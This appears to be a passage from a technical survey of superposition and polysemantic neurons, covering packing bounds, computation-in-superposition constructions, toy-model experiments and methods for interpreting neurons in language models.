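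When all three colours are equally strong, the directions cancel and h is (0, 0), the same vector as when no colour is present, so no decoder can tell these cases apart. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) have the same position in the plane. The encoding itself has lost the difference, and only a limit on how many colours can be present together rules out such collisions.

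### How nearly orthogonal many directions can be

For any N directions of length one in m dimensions, with N larger than m, the Welch bound gives a minimum for the largest overlap:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |d_i \cdot d_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{N-m}{m(N-1)}}$$

Consider a table of the overlaps between 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, including each direction's overlap of 1 with itself. For N directions in m dimensions, the squares of the entries must add up to at least N²/m, which is 100,000 here. The diagonal entries account for 10,000 of that. The remaining 90,000 is spread over almost 100 million entries, so their average square is at least 0.0009 and the largest overlap between two different directions is at least 0.03. For the three colours, the same calculation gives 0.5, which is the overlap they have.

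The bound hardly rises as the number of directions grows, and in 1,000 dimensions it never exceeds 0.032. But it is only a minimum, and an arrangement with overlaps that small may not exist.

Garg and colleagues use a standard argument with random directions to show how many can fit. Set each entry of each direction to 1/√m or −1/√m by tossing a coin. The overlap of two directions is then the average of m random signs, which is usually close to zero. The chance that its size exceeds some tolerance t is at most 2e^(−mt²/2). There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds the tolerance is less than N²e^(−mt²/2). As long as this number is no more than 1, at least one outcome of the coin tosses must keep every pair within the tolerance. N can therefore be as large as

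$$N = e^{m t^2/4}$$

With a tolerance of 0.2, the formula guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 2,000. Doubling the width squares the guaranteed number, which is why papers on superposition often say that a layer can hold exponentially many features. The guarantee is useful only when the tolerance is loose or the width is large. With a tolerance of 0.1, the formula guarantees only 12 directions in 1,000 dimensions, although 1,000 exactly orthogonal ones exist.

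### How many features can be active together

Small overlaps between pairs of features do not ensure that a layer can hold many features at the same time. An overlap of 0.2 matters little when one other feature is active. If ten others are active at full strength, each with that overlap, and all push the reading the same way, the interference is 2, which is twice the full strength of the feature being read.

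Suppose that at most k features are active, that their strengths lie between −1 and 1, and that every reading must be within e of the true value. If no pair overlaps by more than e/k, the interference cannot exceed e. Putting that tolerance into the packing formula gives a sufficient width:

$$m = \frac{4k^2 \ln N}{e^2}$$

The number of features that could be active enters only through a logarithm, but the number that are active enters as a square.

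Garg and colleagues proved that no linear readout can avoid this nearly quadratic growth, even if the readout directions differ from the feature directions. Their proof uses a table of the overlaps between every readout direction and every feature direction. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 for each readout to recover its own feature. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that, if m is too small, any large enough selection of features includes a pair with a substantial overlap in this table. So many of these pairs must exist that some readout overlaps with at least 2k other features, each with a magnitude greater than e/k. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so the error exceeds e when those k features are active together. For on–off features, adding a constant and a nonlinearity to the readout, as a neuron does, makes no significant difference to this growth.

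Sparse recovery needs much less width. There are more features than dimensions, so many sets of strengths produce the same h. Sparse recovery chooses the set with the smallest total absolute strength. For suitable directions, this is the true set whenever at most k features are active, and a width proportional to k log(N/k) is enough. Mathematicians established this in 2006 in work on compressed sensing, which reconstructs signals from few measurements. Subtracting the lowest reading in the colour example is a small case of sparse recovery, with the added condition that strengths cannot be negative.

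A neuron reads its input with one weighted sum, so it cannot do sparse recovery by itself. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative algorithms for sparse recovery. The linear result is more relevant to what the next neuron can use in a single step.

But that result covers the worst possible combination of features, while Vompa considers a typical one. Two random directions overlap by roughly 1/√m, with either sign. If k such overlaps all have the same sign, they add up to k/√m, and keeping this small requires a width proportional to k². With random signs, they partly cancel and add up to roughly √(k/m), so a width proportional to k is enough, apart from a logarithmic factor. With a million possible features, ten of them active and an allowed error of 0.5, the formula that covers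 every combination requires about 22,000 dimensions. Vompa's formula requires about 1,500 to read a given combination correctly with 99 per cent probability, if there is no other noise.

The next table compares the growth of the three widths for a million features. The formulas leave out constants and the allowed error, so the numbers are not estimates for a real layer.

| Active features k | One linear readout, every combination: k² ln N | One linear readout, typical combination: k ln N | Sparse recovery: k ln(N/k) |
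|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 10 | 1,382 | 138 | 115 |
| 30 | 12,434 | 414 | 312 |

Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for ReLU readouts with a negative constant, which pushes small positive interference below zero. Their features were either on or off, and the readout only had to identify which were on. A layer can handle up to about m/log N active features at once if each is active at random, but only about √m if the readout must succeed for every combination, even with the most evenly spread directions. In 1,000 dimensions with 10,000 features, these formulas give about 109 and 32, again ignoring constant factors.

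Training reduces an average loss, so typical combinations of features probably matter more for a language model than the worst ones. However, "typical" in these proofs means that the directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together. In real text, related features occur together, and the embedding directions for related words overlap a good deal. Their interference may not cancel as Vompa's calculation assumes, though it may also do less harm between related features.

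### Computing with shared neurons

So far the features were already in h and only had to be read. An MLP layer also has to compute new features from old ones. For example, a feature for "French recipe" could be the logical AND of "French" and "recipe", which is 1 only if both are 1. One ReLU neuron can compute it by adding the two inputs and subtracting 1. With 1,000 input features there are 499,500 pairs, so a layer with one neuron per pair would be enormous.

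In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) construct a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons when N is large enough. They assume that each feature is either on or off and that no more than a fixed number are on at once. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features with a weight of 1 and adds a constant of −1, so it becomes active when at least two features in its subset are on. To read the AND of two features, one averages the activations of all the neurons that read both.

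For example, suppose eight neurons read both "French" and "recipe", and one of them also reads "wine". On a French recipe that does not mention wine, all eight activations are 1, and so is the average. On a French text about wine that is not a recipe, seven activations are 0 and one is 1, so the average is 0.125. On a French recipe with wine, seven are 1 and one is 2, so the average is 1.125. A threshold of 0.5 correctly separates the two recipes from the other text.

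The error comes from neurons that also happen to read other features that are present. As the layer gets wider, the construction gives each neuron a smaller share of the features, so fewer of the neurons for any pair also read a given third feature. The layer still has enough neurons for every pair, because the number per pair depends on N, not on the width.

Every neuron in this layer is polysemantic. A neuron that takes input from "French", "recipe", "wine" and several hundred other features is active when any two of them are present, so it does not represent the AND of any particular pair. Finding "French recipe" requires knowing which neurons to average.

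For very large N, the required number of neurons grows only as the eighth power of log N, divided by the square of the allowed error, whereas the number of pairs grows as N². Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, log₂ N to the eighth power is about 25 billion, while one neuron per pair would take 500 billion. Ignoring constants, an allowed error of 0.1 would multiply the 25 billion by 100 and cancel the saving. The construction shows that neurons can share this work in principle, but it does not give a useful estimate for the layers of today's models.

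In a transformer, an MLP layer also has to read features that already overlap in the residual stream. Hänni and colleagues adapt the construction by making each neuron's read weights the sum of the readout directions for the features in its selection. The neurons then pick up interference from the stream as well. Their theorem for this case gives a width of about √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, although the paper's abstract gives a larger width, N^(2/3). They also give N^(2/3) for deep networks with a fixed number of active features. In these networks, they follow each layer that computes ANDs with a layer that cleans up the features, because errors would otherwise build up from layer to layer.

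### A limit on computation

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit on such sharing. Their proof relies on counting the tasks one architecture can perform with different weights. Suppose a network has to output M particular ANDs in a specified order. There are M! possible orders (M × (M − 1) × … × 1), and each needs different weights. The weights must therefore contain at least log₂(M!) bits, which is roughly M log₂ M.

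For a million ANDs, this comes to about 18.5 million bits. If each weight has 8 bits, the network needs 2.3 million weights. A square table with that many weights connects about 1,520 neurons to 1,520 others. In general, the number of neurons must be at least proportional to √(M log M), so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. This is many more than n, but far fewer than the exponential number that n dimensions can store.

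The limit applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in the family, given suitable weights. Converting the limit from bits to neurons also assumes a fixed number of bits per weight, a fixed number of layers and square tables of weights. The proof needs only inputs with two active features, and it holds even if the network is wrong on a fixed share of a specified set of these inputs, provided that share is below half.

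These conditions explain why Hänni and colleagues can compute N(N − 1)/2 ANDs with fewer neurons than the limit seems to allow. Computing all the pairs is one fixed task, so the weights do not have to specify which pairs to compute or in what order. A language model probably falls between a single fixed task and Adler and Shavit's whole family of tasks. It has to learn which combinations of features matter, and that takes up space in the weights, but it does not need to be able to perform every task in the family.

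Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to their limit, with a width proportional to √M log M. It computes the chosen ANDs exactly when at most two input features are active, and its inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. If each input feature affects only a few outputs, they assign each output a group of neurons, let the groups overlap, and send each group the inputs its output depends on. This is more orderly than choosing features for each neuron at random, but most neurons still serve several outputs.

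### Constructed weights and trained weights

All of these constructions rely on features being sparse. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. If many features are active at once, a layer needs more width for storage and computation. Hänni and colleagues' proofs also cover only on–off features, whereas some properties of text, such as how positive a review is, come in degrees.

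The proofs do not show that training would find such weights. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and chose the readouts knowing those weights. Gradient descent may find a less efficient arrangement, or one where features share neurons for other reasons. Small trained networks have developed some similar arrangements, but only on particular tasks and with particular losses.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that every pairwise AND can be read from a wide enough layer with random weights, using a suitable weighted sum. A researcher could therefore find "French recipe" in a layer that has never been trained. Finding it in a trained layer does not by itself show that training put it there or that any later layer uses it.

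## Experiments on small networks with known features

Gradient descent may or may not find weights like the ones in these constructions. This is hard to check in language models because nobody has a list of the features they contain. If a neuron responds to both French text and recipes, two features may share it, or it may stand for one property that has no name. Researchers therefore train small networks on artificial data, for which they choose the features, how often each is present and how much each matters. They can then see from the trained weights which features the network represents and which overlap.

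The best-known experiments of this kind are those of Elhage and colleagues. Each input is a list of N feature strengths. A feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the N strengths into a vector h with m entries, using the same sum of directions as before, and then restore them:

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(d_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

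The direction d_i, which can now have any length, both stores feature i and reads it back. A network that reproduces its own input in this way is an autoencoder. Training adjusts the directions and the constants b_i to reduce the average of

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2$$

The researchers assigned each feature an importance I_i to represent how much that feature would improve a real model's predictions. The small network applies no nonlinearity to h itself, so h resembles a residual stream more than a layer of neurons.

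### Five features in two dimensions

In one experiment, a network had to fit five features of different importance into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

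The ReLU in the readout makes this possible. Without it, the loss behaves like a sum of two parts:

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - |d_i|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

The first part is the error from storing features too weakly or not at all, and the second is the error from interference. A linear network never reduces its total error by storing more features than it has dimensions, and the linear networks that Elhage and colleagues trained always kept only the most important features. With ReLU and no constants, negative overlaps cause no error when only one feature is present, as in the earlier one-dimensional example.

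A pentagon also has positive overlaps. Neighbouring unit-length directions overlap by 0.31 and non-neighbouring ones by −0.81. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, the five readings after ReLU are 1, 0.31, 0.31, 0 and 0, so the squared error is 0.19. With two opposite pairs, the error is 0 for each of the four stored features and 1 for the dropped one. If all five are equally important and equally likely, the average error is 0.2, slightly worse than the pentagon's.

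Training improves on this by making the constants negative and the directions longer. With constants of −0.45 and directions of length 1.2, the readings for a feature at full strength are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. However, a feature at half strength now gets a reading of only 0.28. The pentagon's readings also lose more accuracy than the pairs' when several features are present together, which explains why the pentagon appeared only in the sparser data.

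### Dedicated, shared and dropped features

Elhage and colleagues drew a phase diagram, a chart that shows which solution occurs under which conditions, for networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied the importance of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied the probability that each feature was present from 1 to 0.01. For each combination of values, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. Depending on the conditions, the networks dropped the second feature, represented both features in the one dimension, or used the dimension only for the second feature. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp.

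The on–off features A and B from the earlier one-dimensional example give a simple version of the diagram. Let p be the probability that each is present, and let B have importance I. If the network reports a dropped feature as always absent, dropping B costs Ip and dropping A costs p. Sharing fails only when both are present, and costs (1 + I)p². Sharing is therefore best when

$$p < \frac{\min(1, I)}{1 + I}$$

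For equally important features, this gives the earlier threshold of one half. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, sharing is better only when each is present on fewer than about 9 per cent of inputs. Otherwise the dimension represents only the more important feature. The boundaries in the experiment differed from these because its features varied in strength, but the pattern was the same.

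A fourth outcome is possible in a network without constants. Shi and colleagues cite an exact calculation by Tom McGrath for the same two features, published as a comment on the original work. When both features are important and usually present, both weights can settle near 0.71. The network then stores roughly the sum of the two features and gives the same reading for both.

### Fractions of a dimension

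Sharing can be more or less even. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure it by a feature's capacity, which is the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies:

$$C_i = \frac{(d_i \cdot d_i)^2}{\sum_j (d_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

In the pentagon, the squared overlaps in the sum are 1 for feature i itself, 0.095 for each of its two neighbours and 0.655 for each of the other two, which add up to 2.5. Each feature therefore has a capacity of 1/2.5, or 0.4, and the five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions. A feature orthogonal to all others has a capacity of 1, and a dropped feature has a capacity of 0.

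Elhage and colleagues had used an equivalent measure in an experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As they made the features sparser, the capacities did not fall smoothly. They clustered at a few values, each of which corresponds to a regular arrangement of directions:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
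| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a twisted cube) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The networks arranged features in opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity. Many of them divided the 30 dimensions into small groups, each holding one arrangement of features, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its group. Capacities also changed abruptly during training. In one network, the loss dropped at the same moments that some features' capacities jumped.

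Elhage and colleagues suspected that such neat shapes were partly peculiar to their model. Even in small networks, the shapes change when features differ. When five otherwise identical features form a pentagon, making one rarer lets the others move closer to it. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer, the best solution drops it and stores the remaining four as two pairs. Gradient descent often missed the best solution in these two-dimensional networks, so the researchers trained each one several times and kept the result with the lowest loss.

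Capacity measures only how much features overlap. In the earlier example of three colours in a plane, each colour has a capacity of 2/3, but no decoder can distinguish all three being present at equal strength from none being present.

### A threshold for sharing

Scherlis and colleagues studied when a network gives a feature a fraction of a dimension rather than a whole one or none. Their task requires computation as well as storage. The network has to output one number, the sum of the features' squared strengths, each weighted by that feature's importance v_i. It has fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs, so the solution can be calculated exactly.

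The answer depends on kurtosis, a measure of how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values. For a quantity with an average of zero, kurtosis is the average of its fourth power divided by the square of its average squared value. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a feature is present with probability p, and its strength when present is spread evenly over an interval centred on zero, its kurtosis is 1.8/p.

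If the features are independent and have a variance of 1 and kurtosis k, the average loss is

$$(k-1)\sum_i (|d_i|^2 - v_i)^2 \;+\; 2\sum_{i \neq j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

Here d_i lists the weights from feature i to all the neurons. The first part is the error in each feature's own contribution, and the second is interference. At a kurtosis of 3, both parts count equally. If every feature also has an importance of 1, the formula is twice the one for the linear autoencoder, where sharing brings no gain. Above 3, the first part counts relatively more, so accepting some interference to represent more features can lower the loss.

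At a kurtosis of 3 or less, the best solution needs no sharing. It gives full dimensions to the most important features and drops the rest. Above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions. The network gives capacity to whichever feature would reduce the loss most, until a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares, and by less for the dropped features.

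For the feature distribution above, a kurtosis of 3 corresponds to p = 0.6. Consider a network with six features and three neurons, where five of the features have importance 1. At p = 0.05, the kurtosis k is 36. According to the formulas, the sixth feature then gets a full dimension if its importance is at least 2.3, is dropped if its importance is at most 0.09, and shares dimensions with other features if its importance is between those values. At p = 0.6, the sixth feature goes directly from dropped to fully represented as its importance passes 1.

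Trained networks that used ReLU and GELU instead of squaring showed the same general pattern. The threshold is specific to this task and loss, and to independent features, but it explains why sparsity encourages sharing in a model that computes something.

The two models differ in how they arrange shared features. In the autoencoder's small groups, rotating the axes could leave each axis with only a few features. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, all the shared features belong to one large group, and each neuron responds to many of them no matter how the axes are rotated. The task and the architecture therefore affect how polysemantic neurons become, even when the number of features and their sparsity stay the same.

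### Features that occur together

Some features in text tend to occur together, such as those related to cooking in a recipe, while others rarely do, such as "written in French" and "written in Japanese". Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that always appeared together and on features that never did. Features that never appeared together tended to point in opposite directions, which adds no error with a ReLU readout. Features that always appeared together were orthogonal if there was room, and otherwise pointed in similar directions.

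One network had to represent two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. It used orthogonal directions for the features within each set, so only features from different sets overlapped. If real models do the same, their features may interfere little within one kind of text, even though the model as a whole is in superposition.

When the network had very little space and the features were not sparse, it merged pairs of features that appeared together. It stored roughly their sum and lost the difference between them.

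Overlap is mostly harmful in these experiments, but it can also help. Prieto and colleagues (2026), whose results Shi and colleagues review, studied networks in which correlated features contribute to each other's reconstruction. Suppose features A and B are always both present at a strength of 1 or both absent, and each has a single weight of 0.71. When they are present, h is 1.41, and multiplying it by 0.71 gives a reading of 1 for each feature. Each feature gets half of its reading from the other.

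This code saves a dimension and has smaller weights. The squares of its weights add up to 1, whereas giving each feature its own dimension would make them add up to 2. A penalty on large weights therefore favours this code even when there is room to keep the features apart. But when A appears alone, the network outputs 0.5 for both features. Whether the overlap helps depends on how often that happens.

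When Prieto and colleagues trained networks with a narrow hidden layer or a penalty on large weights, the networks arranged features in clusters and cycles similar to those other researchers have found in language models. This fits the evidence from word embeddings that related features overlap. It also complicates the idea that overlap is only a harmful side effect of storing more features. A method designed to find a separate direction for every feature could count a useful cluster as a failure.

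### Networks with neurons in the hidden layer

The hidden layer of the basic autoencoder has no privileged basis. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and left out its constants. They gave the new network ten features and five neurons. For each level of sparsity they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss:

| Probability that a feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Features that share the other neurons |
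|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | none |
| about 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 features in 2 neurons |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 features in 3 neurons |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 features in 4 neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 8 features in 5 neurons |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 10 features in 5 neurons |

In the last row, each feature activates a different pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them, so it responds to four features. Adding the nonlinearity aligned features with neurons, but sparsity determined whether each neuron responded to one feature or several.

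Copying the input does not require a nonlinearity in the hidden layer, which is a weakness of this experiment. If the hidden neurons have constants, training makes the constants large enough to keep every neuron active, and the layer becomes linear. So Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which does require a nonlinearity. Computing the absolute value of one feature x takes two ReLU neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with 40 hidden neurons could therefore compute the absolute values of 20 features without sharing neurons, but the researchers gave it 100 features of steadily decreasing importance.

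When every feature was present 30 per cent of the time or more, all the neurons were monosemantic. At 1 per cent, some neurons were monosemantic and others were highly polysemantic, and the monosemantic ones tended to represent the most important features. At 0.1 per cent, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. Many neurons had one large weight for a primary feature and smaller weights for others. Someone who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would see the primary feature and miss the rest.

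The researchers traced how some of the shared neurons worked. One type has input weights of 2 for feature A and −0.5 for feature B, and output weights of 0.5 for A and 2 for B. If B is −1, the activation is 0.5, which adds the correct value of 1 to B's output and only 0.25 to A's. If A is 1, the activation is 2, which adds the correct value of 1 to A's output but also adds 4 to B's. A second neuron corrects this error by strongly lowering B's output whenever A is positive. B's output then falls below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to 0.

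This result is clear evidence that gradient descent can produce neurons that share a computation. But the features were independent and artificial, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far the results apply to real networks.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of neurons

In all these experiments, neurons became polysemantic because there were too few of them to give each feature its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues studied networks that had enough neurons for every feature, and found that some features shared neurons anyway. The sharing results from random starting weights combined with either a penalty on activations or noise, both of which favour using few neurons per feature.

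An autoencoder with many neurons can be trained on inputs that each contain a single feature, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations. Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons, and one of these is the largest by chance. For example, feature A might have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three neurons. Reducing the reconstruction error multiplies all three weights by the same factor, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from each. If one update multiplies them by 1.12 and then subtracts 0.03, the weights become 0.53, 0.306 and 0.194, so the largest grows the most and the smallest shrinks.

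As the reconstruction improves, the factor falls towards 1 and the penalty matters more. The smaller weights shrink to zero, and one neuron ends up representing the feature. The penalty is smaller in this case. For example, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) have the same length, but the absolute values of their components add up to 1.4 and 1, respectively.

Feature B's largest starting weight may happen to be on the same neuron as feature A's. If both weights are positive, the network wrongly outputs B whenever A is present, and the resulting error pushes the two features apart. If one weight is positive and the other negative, the readout's ReLU removes the interference. Because the two features never occur together in this data, sharing the neuron then causes no error, and the gradient doesn't push them apart. Both weights keep growing in magnitude, and the neuron remains polysemantic.

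Simple probability gives the expected number of such accidents. If 100 features each settle at random on one of m neurons, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1/m chance of landing on the same neuron. A layer of 100 neurons would have about 50 such pairs and a layer of 1,000 about 5, roughly half of them with opposite signs. A shared neuron would become unlikely only with around 10,000 neurons, the square of the number of features. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports that, according to the mathematical analysis, a constant fraction of these collisions ends in polysemantic neurons, even when neurons outnumber features.

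This result depends heavily on the training data. If A and B sometimes appeared together, their opposite weights would cancel and the network would miss both, so separating them would reduce the training loss. Experiments are needed to show how often collisions survive in such data. Lecomte and colleagues call for measurements of how much performance a network would lose if it had fewer polysemantic neurons. Their abstract presents the mechanism as a second cause of polysemantic neurons that can operate alongside a shortage of neurons.

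A feature that shares a neuron by accident could have had its own without any loss of accuracy, but if a layer has fewer neurons than features, giving each feature its own neuron means dropping some features.

### Computing 100 functions with 50 neurons

One line of experiments shows how easily researchers can misinterpret even a small network. Shi and colleagues describe three studies, all with the same senior author. In the first, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute ReLU(f_i) for each of 100 sparse features, whose strengths could be positive or negative. One neuron can compute one of these functions exactly, so an obvious solution is to compute 50 of them exactly and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution, and Braun and colleagues took this as evidence that the network computed more functions than it had neurons.

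Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found another explanation in the network's design. A fixed random embedding turned the features into vectors, and a residual connection carried these vectors past the neurons to the output. Because the random directions overlapped slightly, each output also contained small amounts of other features. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task was mathematically equivalent to training the neurons alone to produce

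$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(f) + Mf$$

where M is a table of small weights that comes from the overlaps. The neurons were therefore learning a linear mixture of the features as well as the 100 functions.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage over the obvious solution disappeared. It also disappeared when they trained a network with the mixture and then continued training it without the mixture. As they increased the size of the random weights in M from 0 to 0.08, the advantage rose to a peak near 0.03, then fell. These curves come from single training runs, and they did not fully explain how the network exploited the mixture. But the lower loss was not good evidence that the network had computed 100 functions with 50 neurons.

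Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection and trained on the 100 functions alone. With squared error, the network learned half the features and ignored the rest. The standard deviation of the error across features was 0.999 times its mean; it would be 1 if half the features had no error and the other half had equal errors. When they used powers between 2.5 and 8 instead of squaring the error, the errors became nearly equal across features, and the ratio fell to between 0.028 and 0.046. Ten training runs from different random starts gave almost the same result.

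Raising errors to a higher power in the loss can favor sharing neurons between features over dropping a feature. Suppose a network can either handle one feature perfectly and drop another, with errors of 0 and 1, or handle both imperfectly, with an error of 0.8 on each. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so dropping a feature gives the lower loss. The fourth powers add up to 1 and about 0.82, so sharing gives the lower loss.

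With the fourth power, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron was used by 10 to 12 features. To test this code, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons of another, and the second feature's output became the largest in every pair they tried. They also replaced the trained weights with a simplified version defined by three numbers. Its loss was within a factor of 1.13 of the trained network's, whereas three simpler baselines had losses 26 to 56 times as high. The outputs were inexact, rising on average by only about 0.81 for each unit increase in the correct answer.

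So gradient descent can find a code in which neurons share the computation of many functions, much like the random groups of neurons in Hänni and colleagues' construction, though here it did so only when the loss penalised large errors heavily. The absolute-value networks shared neurons under ordinary squared error, perhaps because the ReLU at their output removed some of the interference. Adler and colleagues (2025) also found evidence of organised sharing in small networks they trained to compute ANDs. The signs of the weights revealed groups of neurons that carried inputs to particular outputs. A language model's loss is not a power of the error in each feature, so these experiments don't establish how often its neurons share computations.

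### From interference to the effect of width

The loss of language models falls along a fairly regular curve as the models get larger. Liu and colleagues (2025) propose that superposition explains part of this regularity. If a model stores many more features than it has dimensions, and their directions are spread roughly evenly, the average squared overlap between two directions is 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. The average is 0.001 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.0005 in 2,000. If the loss comes mainly from interference between features and is proportional to the squared overlaps, doubling the number of dimensions should halve the loss.

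In small autoencoders, the loss did fall approximately as 1/m when most features were in superposition. The result depends on how common the features are. If the probability of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α and α is large enough, the arrangement of the directions changes and the loss falls approximately as 1/m^(2(α−1)), or 1/m² when α is 2.

Liu and colleagues compared the prediction with openly available language models. They treated each token as a feature and examined the model's last step, which computes each token's score by comparing the residual stream with that token's vector. These vectors have to overlap because a vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens and the residual stream has only a few thousand dimensions. Token frequencies had an α of about 1, so the expected loss, based on the small networks, was close to 1/m. The fitted exponent was 0.91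 ± 0.04. With that exponent, doubling the width would remove about 47 per cent of the part of the loss that depends on width, compared with 50 per cent for an exponent of 1.

The match is encouraging, but other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. Larger models in the same family usually have more layers as well as greater width, which makes the effect of width harder to isolate. The evidence for overlap comes from the token vectors at the end of the model, so it does not show that interference determines the loss in the rest of the network, or that MLP neurons are polysemantic. A stronger test would vary width and feature frequency separately and check whether the measured interference predicts the change in loss.

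## What neurons in trained language models respond to

Researchers have no list of a language model's features to check against, so they have to infer what a neuron does from its weights and its activations on text. These two kinds of evidence can lead to different conclusions.

### Ways of reading a neuron

The usual first step is to run the model on a large body of text, record the neuron's activation at every token and look at the passages with the highest values. If the top 20 all mention Colorado, "Colorado" is a reasonable first guess. But 20 passages are a tiny sample, because a neuron active on 1 per cent of the tokens in a corpus of 10 billion has 100 million activations. If the neuron usually has an activation of about 9 on French text and about 4 on recipes, the top 20 passages will all be French and won't show that it also responds to recipes. In a corpus with no French text,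 the same neuron would look like a recipe neuron. For gated neurons, researchers also have to look at the most negative activations.

A neuron adds its write weights u_i, multiplied by its activation a_i, to the residual stream. The model's last step scores each token by taking the dot product of the residual stream with that token's vector t. If the neuron's output reached this step unchanged, it would change the token's score by a_i (u_i · t). Suppose u_i · t is 0.5 for "Paris" and −0.2 for "banana". An activation of 4 then raises the score for "Paris" by 2 and lowers the score for "banana" by 0.8. Ignoring the rescaling that many models apply before the last step, this makes "Paris" about 16 times as likely relative to "banana" as it was before. Ranking the vocabulary by u_i · t shows which tokens the neuron promotes.

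Such a list can reveal a role that is not apparent from the texts that activate a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −u_i, and "John" should be near the bottom of a list ranked by u_i · t.

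A vocabulary list may not be very informative for a neuron in an early layer, because later layers transform the neuron's output. The neuron might write a signal for "the subject is plural", which later neurons can use even though it matches no single token. Shone and Dunlap tested how serious this problem is by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

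Researchers can also start with a property, rather than a neuron, and train a probe to detect it. A sparse probe uses only a few neurons, or just one. If a single neuron separates French from English news articles with 95 per cent accuracy, it carries information about French. But the neuron might also respond to recipes, and a test set without recipes would not show this. Researchers also cannot use probes to discover a property they did not think to test.

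Researchers can also write a description of the neuron, or have a language model write one, and score it by how well it predicts the activations. In the best-known version, a language model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The square of this correlation is the share of the variance in the real activations that the predictions explain, after the best rescaling.

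This score depends mostly on the strongest activations. Suppose the activations on a five-word text are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, with the 8 on the name of a city and the 2 on the word "contract". Given the description "names of cities", the model predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, so the description explains 94 per cent of the variance, although it leaves out contracts. A correct description can also get a low score if the neuron responds only to cities, but so unevenly that no short description predicts which cities activate it strongly.

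### The first large studies

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva and colleagues (2021) had people read the texts that most activated a sample of neurons in a 16-layer language model and note any recurring patterns. They found an average of about 3.6 patterns per neuron. Patterns in lower layers were mostly superficial, such as texts ending in the same word, while those in upper layers more often concerned meaning. The average is not a count of unrelated meanings, since a neuron for television could get one pattern for series titles and another for season numbers.

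In the same year, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that top-activating texts can be misleading. BERT is a transformer trained to fill in missing words. The sentences that most activated a unit in one dataset would suggest a clear concept, but the top sentences from another dataset would suggest a different one. The top sentences for random directions looked about as coherent as those for single units.

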